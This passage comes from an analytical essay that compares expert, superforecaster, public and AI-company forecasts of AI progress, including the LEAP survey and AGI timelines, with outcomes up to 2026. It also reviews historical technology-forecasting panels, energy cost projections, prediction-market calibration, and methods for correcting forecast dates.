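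The Clay institute waits at least two years after publication before it pays the prize, and many of those who gave low forecasts thought this practically ruled out 2027 and 2030. They were forecasting how quickly the prize would be awarded. If LEAP's organisers wait for the award before they settle the question, the forecast for 2027 will score well even though AI solved the problem in 2026.

### Other forecasts that an outcome can test

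Most of LEAP's forecasts are for 2030 or later. The table lists the others, and those for 2030 that AI has already passed.

| Question | When asked | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps solve a Millennium Prize problem | August–September 2025 | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | September 2026 |
| Best score on FrontierMath | Summer 2025 | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
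| Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI | 2025 | 4% in 2025 | 5.7% |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | November–December 2025 | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% to 53% by about the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Not stated | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
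| US, UK or EU restricts the first release of an AI system on safety grounds | May–June 2026 | 25% by 2028, 50% by 2030 | A US order in June 2026 that came after the release, so it did not count |

FrontierMath is a set of problems that a doctoral student in mathematics might spend several days on. The best model had solved 19% of them when the organisers surveyed the experts. Only 23% of the experts expected AI to score 90% or more by the end of 2030, and AI did so about four years before that date. Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel's forecasts, but the score was already 40% at the end of 2025.

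The coding forecast proved wrong even sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, a score the median expert had expected at the end of 2030. Todd gives 53% for the end of 2025. These percentages rest on very few problems. A reader of the institute's post commented that the set held 15, and that each of the four best models had solved only one when the organisers asked. GPT-5.2 solved five, and 53% would be eight. A forecast of 14% meant that a model would solve about two, so a few more solutions made the panel look years out of date.

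METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, measures software tasks by how long they take a skilled person. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about these tasks from 20 April to 11 May 2026. When the survey opened, the longest task that a model could complete 80% of the time took a person 1.5 hours. On 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which managed 3.1 hours, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). So most of the rise that the median expert expected by December had happened before the survey closed, and the result had already passed the public's median forecast of 3 hours. Todd forecast 6 hours, and in October he thought that his forecast was on track.

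The forecast for the share of working hours assisted by AI is a less clear case. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a page on the prediction market site Manifold, gives the panel's medians as 4% for 2025 and 8% for 2027. Todd counts the 2025 forecast as too low, since the actual share was 5.7%. But the organisers had shown respondents a baseline of 2%, from an early version of the study that measures the share. A later version gave a range for November 2024 with a midpoint of 4.1%. The forecast was too low mainly because the baseline was too low. The panel expected the share to double, but it grew by only about two fifths, if the 4.1% and 5.7% measurements are comparable.

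One question was about governments restricting the release of AI models. Two days after the survey closed on 10 June 2026, the American government suspended access by foreign nationals to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that this did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. A minister who wanted to know whether governments would soon intervene would probably have counted it.

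Nobody can yet score the forecasts about money and infrastructure. The median expert expected private investment in AI to double from $130 billion in 2024 to $260 billion by 2030, and AI's share of American electricity use to rise from about 1% to 7%. The median forecast for very large data centres was 92 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. That figure is in the middle of the International Energy Agency's projected range, so the panel may have borrowed it. Two forecasts for 2027 will be interesting to check because they depend on companies selling a product, not on a test score. Experts expected driverless cars to provide about 7% of American ride-hailing trips that year, and drugs discovered with AI to make up 1.6% of the sales of recently approved drugs.

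### How much the groups differed

Murphy and colleagues compared experts and the public on 68 forecasts from the first three surveys. The public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of them and more on 21%. The public's median forecast for FrontierMath in 2030 was 50%, compared with the experts' 75%, and for working hours it was 10%, compared with 18%. Where AI has since progressed faster than both groups expected, the experts' forecasts were therefore closer.

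Computer scientists, company staff, economists and policy researchers in LEAP's expert group gave similar answers, and the few differences were rarely significant. Company staff did not forecast much faster progress than the others, although some of them see models before the public does. Few respondents came from top laboratories, so the company staff may not have been very close to the newest models. In Austria's survey of the 1990s, by contrast, respondents from business were the most hopeful about commercial success. Giving more weight to any one profession in LEAP would not have corrected the Millennium forecast.

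The superforecasters expected slightly less progress than the experts in 2025, but by 2026 this had partly reversed. Asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time, the median superforecaster answered 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. The superforecasters may have changed their views faster as evidence came in, which is one of the habits that made them superforecasters. They had been more hopeful about drugs from the start, expecting AI-discovered products to make up 45% of new drug sales in 2040, compared with the experts' 25%.

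Disagreement between individuals was much larger than disagreement between groups. Murphy and colleagues estimate that differences between people account for 51% of the total variation in experts' forecasts, and each person's own uncertainty for the other 49%. Asked for the probability of a Millennium solution by 2040, a quarter of the experts said 30% or less and another quarter said 81% or more. The organisers hope to identify the people who are accurate in the short run and then look at what they believe about the long run. This approach has little support from the 2022 tournament, where accuracy on the early questions was unrelated to views about distant risks.

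### Expected impact and the date of 2050

Wave 8, conducted in April and May 2026, was the first to repeat a question from the first wave. Panellists rated how important they expected AI to be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the American statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium.

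Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. The share of these experts who thought level 8 the most likely grew from 38% to 53%. Most people (74%) stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one. This is a modest revision after nine months in which AI had passed several of the panel's forecasts years early. The answers predate the Navier–Stokes proof.

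The organisers then asked about artificial general intelligence, which they defined as a commercially available AI system that can do at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional who outperforms nine in ten colleagues. The system may cost up to five times as much as the human labour. This is a lower bar than AI Impacts' "every task", since it leaves out physical work and allows the system to cost more than human workers.

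The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI in this sense would exist before 2100. Assuming it would, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance that it would come by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, and their median year was 2047.

The headline year covers only the cases in which the event happens, just as the World Economic Forum's average dates left out everyone who had answered "never". Multiplying the 80% by the 50% puts the median expert's chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40%, and that chance reaches 50% only in about 2057. These figures are rough because the median of one answer can't strictly be multiplied by the median of another.

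Respondents were also forecasting a future vote rather than the arrival of AGI itself, because the question will resolve when more than half of LEAP's panellists agree that AGI exists. This rule spares the organisers from testing AI in every occupation. But panellists may be slow to recognise a system that meets the definition, or may raise their standards as AI improves, and the vote would then come later than the technology. A panellist who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks that colleagues will argue about it for a decade should answer 2050. The panel's membership in 2050 is also unlikely to be the same as today's, and the organisers have promised only three years.

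### Forecasts of harm and benefit

The next two surveys were about the consequences of AI. In Wave 9, experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. The organisers also asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of the world's people within a five-year period. The median expert said 2% when told to assume slow progress in AI up to 2030 and 10% when told to assume rapid progress.

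In Wave 10, in June and July 2026, the panel answered the same kind of paired question about benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that experts expected American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 after rapid progress and 85 after slow progress. They expected rich countries to grow 5% a year in 2050 if progress was rapid, more than double the recent rate. The world's average life satisfaction score was 5.44 out of 10 in 2025, and most groups' median forecasts had it rising only to about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040, whether AI progress was slow or rapid.

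Only one of the scenarios can come true, so a reviewer can never check the other forecast in each pair. That makes it impossible to check the difference between the two forecasts, which is what the organisers most wanted to know.

### Complaints about the summaries

In Wave 5, which the institute published in February 2026, the organisers asked when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, the institute's own test of forecasting accuracy. The median superforecaster answered 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. In its blog post, the institute called the superforecasters "the most bullish group" on this subject.

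Good Judgment, which keeps the list of superforecasters and sells their forecasts, objected to the word. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) quotes a passage from the institute's full report, missing from the blog post, about how little some panellists thought the milestone would mean. The superforecasters' score dates from a single exercise in 2024, and AI systems now answer different questions. Many of those questions are about weather, sport and share prices, where access to data matters more than judgement. The institute also tests several AI systems every two weeks, so one may pass the mark by luck. Many who gave an early date apparently did so for reasons like these.

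The complaint is fair about the word itself, although the blog post did tell readers that people dispute the milestone's significance. Good Judgment also has a commercial interest in the answer. It does not contest the dates, and events have so far fit the earlier ones better. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench. In September, the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) was more cautious, reporting that the best models were approaching superforecasters' accuracy.

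In a separate contest with a similar result, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by a margin far too small to be significant, though four of the ten people did better than every individual AI system (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). AI had thus come close to the milestone by December 2026 without clearly passing it, and the superforecasters' date of 2028 looks like the best of the three.

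A second complaint concerns what a published number means. Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outcompetes any software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. But according to *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the survey had asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" when they looked back in 2030. A panellist who was certain that 23% would choose it would enter 23, yet might think the chance of rapid progress was close to zero. Another might enter 23 because they saw a 23% chance that the whole panel would choose "rapid". The published figure doesn't distinguish these views, so it is poor evidence of how likely experts think rapid progress is.

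### Company leaders and Todd's comparison

Murphy and colleagues used the 23% to argue that experts expect much slower progress than the heads of AI companies do. The contrast is clear even without that number, since most of the leaders have named dates before 2030 for something like AGI, while the median expert's date is 2050. In October 2026, Todd compared the groups' forecasts with the events of the previous 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were the main group that overestimated it, and only slightly. His rule of thumb is that what the leaders predicted within six months took six to 18 months.

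The table gives some of the leaders' forecasts, mostly from the collection by Murphy and colleagues. The verdicts on coding, agents and Musk's forecast come from *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) by AI Forecast Ledger, a website that tracks well-known predictions.

| Who and when | Forecast | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI, December 2024 | AI smarter than any single person by the end of 2025 | Missed |
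| Sam Altman, OpenAI, January 2025 | AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | Missed |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind, January 2025 | A Millennium problem within 12 to 18 months | Solved after 20 months, by OpenAI |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code within six months | Missed |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | AI equal to Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027 | Nearly due |
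| Dario Amodei, May 2025 | Unemployment of 10–20% within one to five years | Open |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | AGI before January 2029 | Open |
| Demis Hassabis, August 2025 | AGI in five to ten years | Open |

AI Forecast Ledger had settled five forecasts by September 2026 and found that one had come true, the gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. This sounds much harsher than Todd's verdict, but the website counts a forecast as a miss if the event has not happened by the forecast date, whereas Todd considers how late it was. A leader whose predictions all came true a year late would score zero on the website but quite well with Todd.

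Todd's rule also allows for larger errors by leaders than "a little" suggests. If a wait can be three times as long as the leader said, the error is proportionally as large as when a panel forecasts three years for something that takes one. Over six months this hardly matters. The researchers' error on the Millennium problem was still far larger, because they expected a wait of about 30 years and it took less than two.

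Anthropic's forecast is the next important test. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, says that Anthropic seems to be the only AI company with an official date for AGI, and gives reasons to doubt that date. The mathematical results of 2026 arguably meet the forecast's standard in one discipline, but the forecast covers most disciplines, including biology and engineering.

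Todd's choice of forecasts affects how far his ranking can be trusted. He compared the forecasts he had made himself, in a March 2025 article and on LEAP, with other people's. These covered test scores, the length of software tasks, working hours, company revenue and the Millennium problem, and almost all the quantities were rising steeply. He mentions GDP and employment only briefly. Most forecasters had correctly expected no large effects on either by now, whereas Musk and Amodei had predicted enormous ones within a few years. Including more economic questions would have narrowed the gap between the experts and the leaders, or perhaps closed it.

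He also had a stake in the result. His 2025 article argued that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and readers accused him of believing company hype. But he found his own forecasts too slow, and reported that he had given a 7% chance to a Millennium Prize Problem being solved by the end of 2027. Only his revenue forecast, $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026, may prove too high.

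Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median forecasts from a different survey with the results for 2025. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. Forecasts for two other tests were close or fairly close. The median was too low by as much as 20 percentage points only on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. So forecasters did not inevitably underestimate progress by a wide margin, at least over one year. Todd, who was more hopeful than most of LEAP, expected a lower FrontierMath score for the end of 2026 than the forecasters in this survey had expected for the end of 2025.

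*AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of very fast AI progress published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, also did better than the expert medians. Its largest company earned at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic's actual rate, according to Todd, was around $65 billion. On most other measures, progress has been slower than in the scenario. The AI Futures Project first estimated that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, then raised the estimate to about 75% in July 2026 as more data came in. At that speed, a development that the scenario placed a year ahead would take 16 months.

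## Which technologies panels date too early and which too late

The AI panels of 2022 to 2026 mostly expected progress to come later than it did, while most earlier panels expected it too soon. The date of the survey can't fully explain this difference, because Japanese experts in the 1990s predicted some life science advances too late, and the self-driving industry's 2021 forecasts were too early. The cases also differ in field, kind of forecast and who answered.

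### The cases side by side

In the last column of the table, "events" means well-documented events or statistics settle the verdict, and a name means the verdict rests on one study or one reviewer. Austria's survey is not in the table because nobody has checked its answers against what happened.

| Panel | Field | Horizon | Respondents | Kind | Error | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 1964 | Storing and searching records | 10–15 years | RAND staff and outside experts | First use | About right | Events |
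| RAND, 1964 | Translation and IQ tests | 10–26 years | RAND staff and outside experts | First use | 30 to 40 years too early | Events |
| RAND, 1964 | Fusion, weather control, general immunisation | 22–30 years | RAND staff and outside experts | First use | Too early | Events |
| Kahn and Wiener, 1967 | Computers and communication | 33 years | Two analysts | Both | About 80% right | Albright |
| Kahn and Wiener, 1967 | Eight other fields | 33 years | Two analysts | Both | Around half right at best, the rest too early | Albright |
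| Japan, 1977–1992 | Stopping the spread of cancer | 15–21 years | Mostly researchers | First use | Too early | Events |
| Japan, 1992 | Long-range life science | 18–28 years | Mostly researchers | Mostly first use | Many too late | One official review |
| Japan, 1992–2001 | Transport | Up to 30 years | Mostly researchers | Both | Three in four wrong, probably too early | HSE University |
| Britain, 1994–95 | Three of 15 sectors | About 10 years | Companies, universities, government | Both | Too early | Brandes |
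| World Economic Forum, 2015 | 13 wide uses | 3–12 years | Mainly the IT industry | Wide use | Too early on a strict reading | Events |
| World Economic Forum, 2015 | 8 first uses | 6–11 years | Mainly the IT industry | First use | Mixed | Events |
| Employers, 2018 and 2020 | Machines' share of work | 4–7 years | Executives | Wide use | Too early | Later rounds of the same survey |
| Self-driving industry, 2021 | Private cars that need no driver on highways | 3–4 years | Executives | First use | Too early | Events |
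| Self-driving industry, 2021 | Robotaxis at large scale | 5 years or more | Executives | Wide use | Right for some cities, too early worldwide | Events |
| Tournament, 2022 | Green hydrogen and carbon capture | 2 years | Experts and superforecasters | Price and amount | Too early | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Tournament, 2022 | Tests of AI | 2–3 years | Experts and superforecasters | First use | Too late | Events |
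| AI researchers, 2023 | Solving a famous mathematics problem | 27 years | Conference authors | First use | About 24 years too late | Events |
| LEAP, 2025 | Mathematics and coding | 5–12 years | AI experts | First use | Too late | Events |
| AI company leaders, 2024–25 | AI products and abilities | 6–18 months | Heads of companies | Both | Slightly too early | Todd, AI Forecast Ledger |

Panels nearly always dated wide use too early. The two clearest exceptions both concern computing. Kahn and Wiener correctly forecast that businesses everywhere would use computers by 2000, and LEAP's members underestimated the share of working hours in which Americans would use generative AI in 2025. Forecasts of first use ranged from about 40 years too early, for translation software, to about 24 years too late, for the mathematics problem.

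How far ahead a panel forecasts doesn't predict whether its dates will be too early or too late. Participants in the 2022 tournament dated hydrogen too early and AI too late over the same two or three years. The type of respondent seems a better predictor, since executives' dates were nearly always too early while researchers erred both ways. But organisers mostly asked executives about products and researchers about discoveries, so the difference may come from the questions rather than the respondents.

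Some of the findings that rest on one study are less certain, because Brandes had a small sample, HSE University used an unclear standard for judging forecasts, and the Japanese reviewers of life science used a lenient one. Albright's comparison of fields is better supported, because the Japanese reviews match it on computing.

The AI verdicts lean towards "too late" because many of the dates haven't come due. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) measures this effect using 435,259 forecasts on 2,018 events from Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter probability forecasts. In 35 cases, the event had happened before the scheduled date for settling the question, and that date was still in the future. Including those 35 raised the share of events that happened, for a given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points. Most of the AI panels' dates are still in the future,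 compared with 35 in 2,018 on Metaculus, so the effect must be larger for the panels, though still too small to explain the mathematics results.

### Reviews that pool many forecasts

Fye et al. (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, checked whether and when the events forecast in many published documents had happened. They recorded nine attributes of each forecast, including its method and time horizon, and tested which ones affected accuracy. They also rated how much they had to interpret each forecast's wording before they could assess it.

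Only the method and the horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Numerical methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short horizons more accurate than long ones. Expert forecasts, however, included the most events that had happened at all. Fye et al. concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and numerical methods at predicting when.

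Numerical methods and panels are seldom used on the same questions, though. A numerical method needs a quantity that somebody already measures. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* gives the example of a 1972 forecast that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. It reached that level in about 2005, so the forecast, made 28 years ahead, was about five years too early. In 1964 nobody had comparable measurements of how well machines understood language, so a forecaster who wanted a date had to ask people. Some of the advantage of numerical methods may therefore come from easier questions.

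If each method has its own strength, forecasters should combine them, but many don't. *Past speculations of the future*, a review of methods for forecasting new medical technologies, includes eight studies that relied on experts alone, although writers on the subject recommend using more than one method.

Fye et al. also found that forecasts were as likely to overestimate the time an event would take as to underestimate it. This can be consistent with the table, where too-early dates are more common, because a reviewer can only calculate an error in years for events that have happened. Suppose that 100 forecasts have come due and 40 of the events have happened, 20 before the forecast date and 20 after it. The errors in years are evenly split, but 80 of the 100 dates were too early, because the 60 events that haven't happened are also late.

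Forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic technologies were more accurate than the rest, and Fye et al. could not explain why from their data. The result for computers agrees with the American and Japanese reviews, but the one for robots fits badly with the record of self-driving cars and workplace automation. The surveys on those two subjects, however, came after 2013.

Open Philanthropy later commissioned a follow-up study from the same researchers, with a target of at least 400 long-range forecasts. It found the results hard to learn from, partly because old forecasts are often vague and seldom include a confidence level.

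*Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) assesses forecasts that several authors made in the 1990s about the military technology that would exist by 2020, including unmanned systems, guns, missiles and electronic warfare. Experts used published sources to rate the accuracy of each statement, and the average rating was 0.76 on a scale where 1 is fully accurate. Forecasts about gathering and processing information scored much higher than forecasts about physical effects, such as those of guns and missiles, and the difference was highly statistically significant.

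The 0.76 is closer to the Japanese 70% than to Albright's 45%, probably because both give credit to statements that are partly right. Kott and Perconti also reported that 89% of the forecasts named directions of research that had produced results or still looked promising, but that is a very low standard, which even the RAND panel's forecast of fusion power by 1986 would meet. The gap between information and physical technology is more useful because the same experts rated both groups by the same method. Slow consumers can't explain the gap, since governments buy nearly all of this equipment.

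*Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* checked 40 technologies that *MIT Technology Review* had picked as coming breakthroughs and found that only four had passed $10 billion in sales after 10 to 15 years. The article compares this 10% with the 40% or more that Kahn and Wiener got right, and suggests that the magazine did worse because nobody held its forecasters to account. But $10 billion in sales is a much stricter standard than the one Albright's judges used, which was whether something had come true. Many technologies exist for decades without earning that much. The low rate is better evidence that a new technology seldom becomes a large business within 15 years.

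### Energy costs

Energy costs are a good test of whether experts are too hopeful about their own fields, because the prices are on record and the specialists want their technologies to succeed.

Recent studies have found many projections of clean energy costs too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries, according to *Clean technology cost projections*, a compilation of data on solar, wind, battery and hydrogen costs. A forecast that costs will fall slowly implies that the technology will become competitive later, so these errors count as dates that were too late. Wind specialists also underestimated how quickly costs would fall. In a 2015 survey led by the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 163 of them expected a drop of about 24–30% by 2030, but over the next five years costs fell far faster than they had predicted.

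Forecasters can also estimate future costs without asking anyone for a price, by using an experience curve, which assumes that a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. If C₀ is the starting cost and x is total production as a multiple of its starting level, the cost is C(x) = C₀ · x^(−b). Each doubling cuts the cost by 1 − 2^(−b), which is called the experience rate. At a rate of 20%, ten doublings reduce the cost to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of its starting level.

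Meng and colleagues (2021) compared expert forecasts and curve-based forecasts with the actual costs of energy technologies in 2019. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, which reviews this research, reports that the curves did better than the experts. But even the curves mostly overestimated costs, which Meng and colleagues attributed to government policy and to social and market forces.

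Forecasters can date a technology too late if they get the experience rate right but underestimate how fast companies will build. At an experience rate of 20%, cost falls 20% with each doubling of total production, so halving it takes 3.1 doublings. If total production doubles every two years, that takes about six years. A forecaster who expects it to double every four years will predict about 12.

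Experts are also too sure of their estimates. Reviews that compare old forecasts of cost and performance with outcomes find that the actual value falls outside the experts' stated range more often than it should. This overconfidence helps explain why experts' errors surprise them, but it doesn't explain why they are too early in one field and too late in another, since a range that is too narrow can miss on either side.

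Experts seem to do better when asked about a technology's design. Sievert and colleagues (2024) asked experts to rate how complex each component was and how much builders had to customise it, then used the ratings to estimate an experience rate from those of similar technologies. The resulting cost ranges overlapped with 83–100% of the actual costs of onshore wind, solar panels and concentrated solar power, in which mirrors focus sunlight to produce heat. All three became cheaper, so the test provides little evidence about technologies whose costs rise.

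Complexity may also explain why forecasters in the 2022 tournament were too hopeful about hydrogen when others had been too cautious about solar. Factories can mass-produce the part of a hydrogen plant that splits water, but engineers design much of the rest for each site. *The structure of technological learning* shows that the forecast also depends on how forecasters assume experience spreads between regions, designs and parts of the plant. Several reasonable assumptions give materially different costs even at the same experience rate, so forecasters must choose among them before extending the trend for hydrogen.

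### A million forecasts on four platforms

People on a prediction market buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. A price of 70 cents for a contract that pays a dollar implies a 70% chance. Anyone can take part, so the participants are not a panel, but they forecast technology along with many other subjects.

Dickerson, Shinitzky, Peer and colleagues studied 1,014,122 forecasts from Metaculus and three prediction markets (Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold) in a paper published in *PNAS* in October 2026. The forecasts covered ten years and 12 fields, with horizons from a few hours to several years. *The knowability of the future*, the preprint of the study, reports that the platforms were well calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% probability happened about 70% of the time.

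According to the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il, the platforms overstated the chances of events in technology, military conflict and international relations, and understated the chances of election events. Overstating the chance that something will happen by a deadline is much like dating it too early. The errors may differ by field because questions on war, diplomacy and technology are usually about whether something new will happen by a certain day, and mostly it doesn't, whereas an election takes place on schedule and somebody wins.

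If the sample includes questions that closed early because the event had happened, the real overstatement for technology is larger than the measured one. The result is still only indirect evidence about panels, because many questions on these platforms look weeks or months ahead, while the panels looked years or decades ahead. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) analysed 292 million trades on 327,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that on Kalshi the bias varies by field and horizon, and that the effect of the horizon differs between fields. So a bias measured over a month may not hold over ten years.

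The economist Tabarrok praised the *PNAS* study in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026). Decker objected in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* (2026) that calibration is a poor standard. In most sports half of all teams win, so a market that gave every team a 50% chance would be perfectly calibrated and useless. A market that gave each team either a 0% or a 100% chance, and was wrong 1% of the time, would be slightly worse calibrated but far more informative, with a Brier score of 0.01 against 0.25.

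The Brier score can be split into parts that separate the two qualities. Group the N forecasts by stated probability, and let group k contain n forecasts with the probability p, of which a share o came true. If ō is the share of all events that happened, then:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ n(p − o)² − (1/N) Σ n(o − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

The first term of the score is the calibration error. The second, which lowers the score, measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't. The third depends only on the questions. Similarly, if a panel expects every technology in 20 years and half arrive within that time, its dates are right on average but don't help anyone choose between technologies.

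### Explaining the differences

Panels did well on computing because it followed steady trends. Some of their dates were too late because panels often know of a trend but assume that it will slow down, as the RAND population panel did. Energy specialists made the same mistake with solar panels, and the 2022 forecasters made it with AI's scores in mathematics. But panels could not use a trend to date a milestone that needed a method nobody had, such as machine translation in 1964. Trends also end, as the growth of American spending on space did.

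The need for new infrastructure or laws delays wide use much more than first use. This largely explains why panels dated driverless cars, carbon capture and hydrogen too early, as well as nuclear waste disposal and organ transplants in Japan. Solar power also needs permits and grid connections, but it spread faster than specialists expected. Owners can add solar panels a few at a time, whereas a carbon capture plant removes nothing until it is finished. Large projects can still arrive on time if a government has already committed the money, as with the Moon landing. The need for infrastructure or laws does not explain the errors on cancer and fusion, where researchers had not solved the technical problem.

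People change their habits slowly, which may explain the World Economic Forum's worst misses among consumer products, including internet-connected reading glasses, 3D-printed goods and car sharing. It may also explain the Japanese forecast of electronic newspapers. Generative AI is the main counterexample, since workers took it up slightly faster than LEAP expected. It was easy to try because it ran on devices that people already owned and many versions were free. Most first uses of a technology don't depend on habits, so habits can't explain why the AI researchers forecast a date 24 years too late for a mathematics problem.

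Respondents' stake in the result is the usual explanation for dates that are too early. It may make a date a few years earlier, but it doesn't determine which way a panel errs. The explanation fits the British survey, the self-driving executives and the heads of AI companies, and in Austria the top experts from business were the most hopeful. But wind specialists had as much reason as anyone to promise falling costs, and they were too cautious. AI researchers also benefit from enthusiasm about AI, yet they dated its progress too late. LEAP's company staff gave much the same answers as its economists. Employers gain little by exaggerating how much work machines will do, but their dates were too early.

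Paying people to be accurate may not help much either, at least in the short run. Decker found that when traders moved their Polymarket winnings into other markets, the extra money did not make those markets more accurate.

Generous scoring explains much of the difference between reviews of the same kind of forecast. In Japan, partial grades account for most of the headline 70% and for many of the early arrivals in life science. But Fye et al. found that forecasts from government documents came true about as often as others, even though they needed more interpretation, which is some evidence against giving scoring too much weight. The verdicts on solar prices, the number of driverless cars and a computer-checked proof would be the same under any scoring rule.

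Panels tend to date a technology too late when it depends on a measured ability or cost that is improving fast, especially if one company or laboratory can advance it alone. They tend to date it too early when many separate organisations have to build, approve or buy it. Most cases fit this pattern, but two don't. The Japanese experts were 19 years too late on cloning a sheep, which one laboratory could do alone, but no measured trend led up to Dolly. The RAND panel was more than 30 years too early on a machine that could pass an IQ test, even though one laboratory could have built it without other organisations.

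## Whether past errors can correct a panel's AI dates

In spring 2026 LEAP's median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. A minister or investor who knows how earlier panels did might want to correct that date before using it. They could move it later, because panels usually expect new technology too early, or earlier, because recent panels have expected AI advances too late. They could split it into an earlier date for when AI has the ability and a later one for when people use it widely. Or they could ignore it and either extend a measured trend or look only at how much informed people disagree.

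### Seven corrections to one date

A simple way to correct a new panel's date is to multiply its expected wait by the ratio of the actual wait to the expected wait in an old forecast. The RAND panel expected to wait 26 years for a machine that could pass an IQ test, and the real wait was about 60, so the multiplier is 60/26, or 2.3. LEAP's experts expect a wait of 24 years, until 2050. Multiplying by 2.3 makes the wait 55 years and the date 2081.

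| Comparison case | Expected wait | Actual wait | Multiplier | 2050 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 1964: machine scores above 150 on IQ tests | 26 years | About 60 years | 2.3 | 2081 |
| World Economic Forum, 2015: 10% of US cars are driverless | 11 years | At least 18 years | At least 1.6 | 2065 or later |
| Japan, 1992: power stations that turn coal into gas | 13 years | 21 years | 1.6 | 2065 |
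| RAND, 1964: correcting hereditary defects | 36 years | 36 years | 1.0 | 2050 |
| LEAP, 2025: 75% on FrontierMath | 5.5 years | At most 1.2 years | At most 0.22 | 2031 or sooner |
| AI researchers, 2023: famous mathematics problem | 27 years | 3 years | 0.11 | 2029 |
| LEAP, 2025: Millennium Prize problem | 12 years | 1 year | 0.08 | 2028 |

Every row uses the same rule, but the results range from 2028 to 2081. Even whether the date moves earlier or later depends on the choice of comparison case.

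Averaging the cases gives a date that depends on which ones are included. The geometric mean suits multipliers, because a technology that took twice as long as expected and one that took half as long cancel out. For all seven rows the mean is 0.53, which gives 2039. But the last two rows record the same event. Dropping LEAP's row gives 2043, and dropping both gives 2051, almost exactly the panel's original date.

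The table is better evidence that the panel's range is too narrow. The median expert put the middle half of the probability between 2039 and 2065, which corresponds to multipliers from 0.54 to 1.63. Only the coal and gene therapy cases fall inside that range, and coal only barely. Seven hand-picked cases prove little, but experts' ranges for energy costs were also too narrow, as was the RAND panel's final range for the IQ test.

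### Moving the date later

Panels in several countries and decades tended to predict dates that were too early, on subjects as different as transport, office work and consumer goods. That breadth is the main reason to expect LEAP's dates to be too early as well. LEAP's AGI question is also more like the older questions than its test-score questions are, because it is about jobs, and its date depends on the last non-physical occupation that AI masters. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, forecast that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete, which AI Forecast Ledger lists as a miss. Software did become good at reading many kinds of scan, but radiologists also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for mistakes.

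However, most of the early dates were for things that many organisations had to build, approve or buy. LEAP's definition requires only that one company sell one system that can do the work, even if few customers want it. Carmakers' failure to put 28.9 million driverless cars on American roads is poor evidence about when that will happen.

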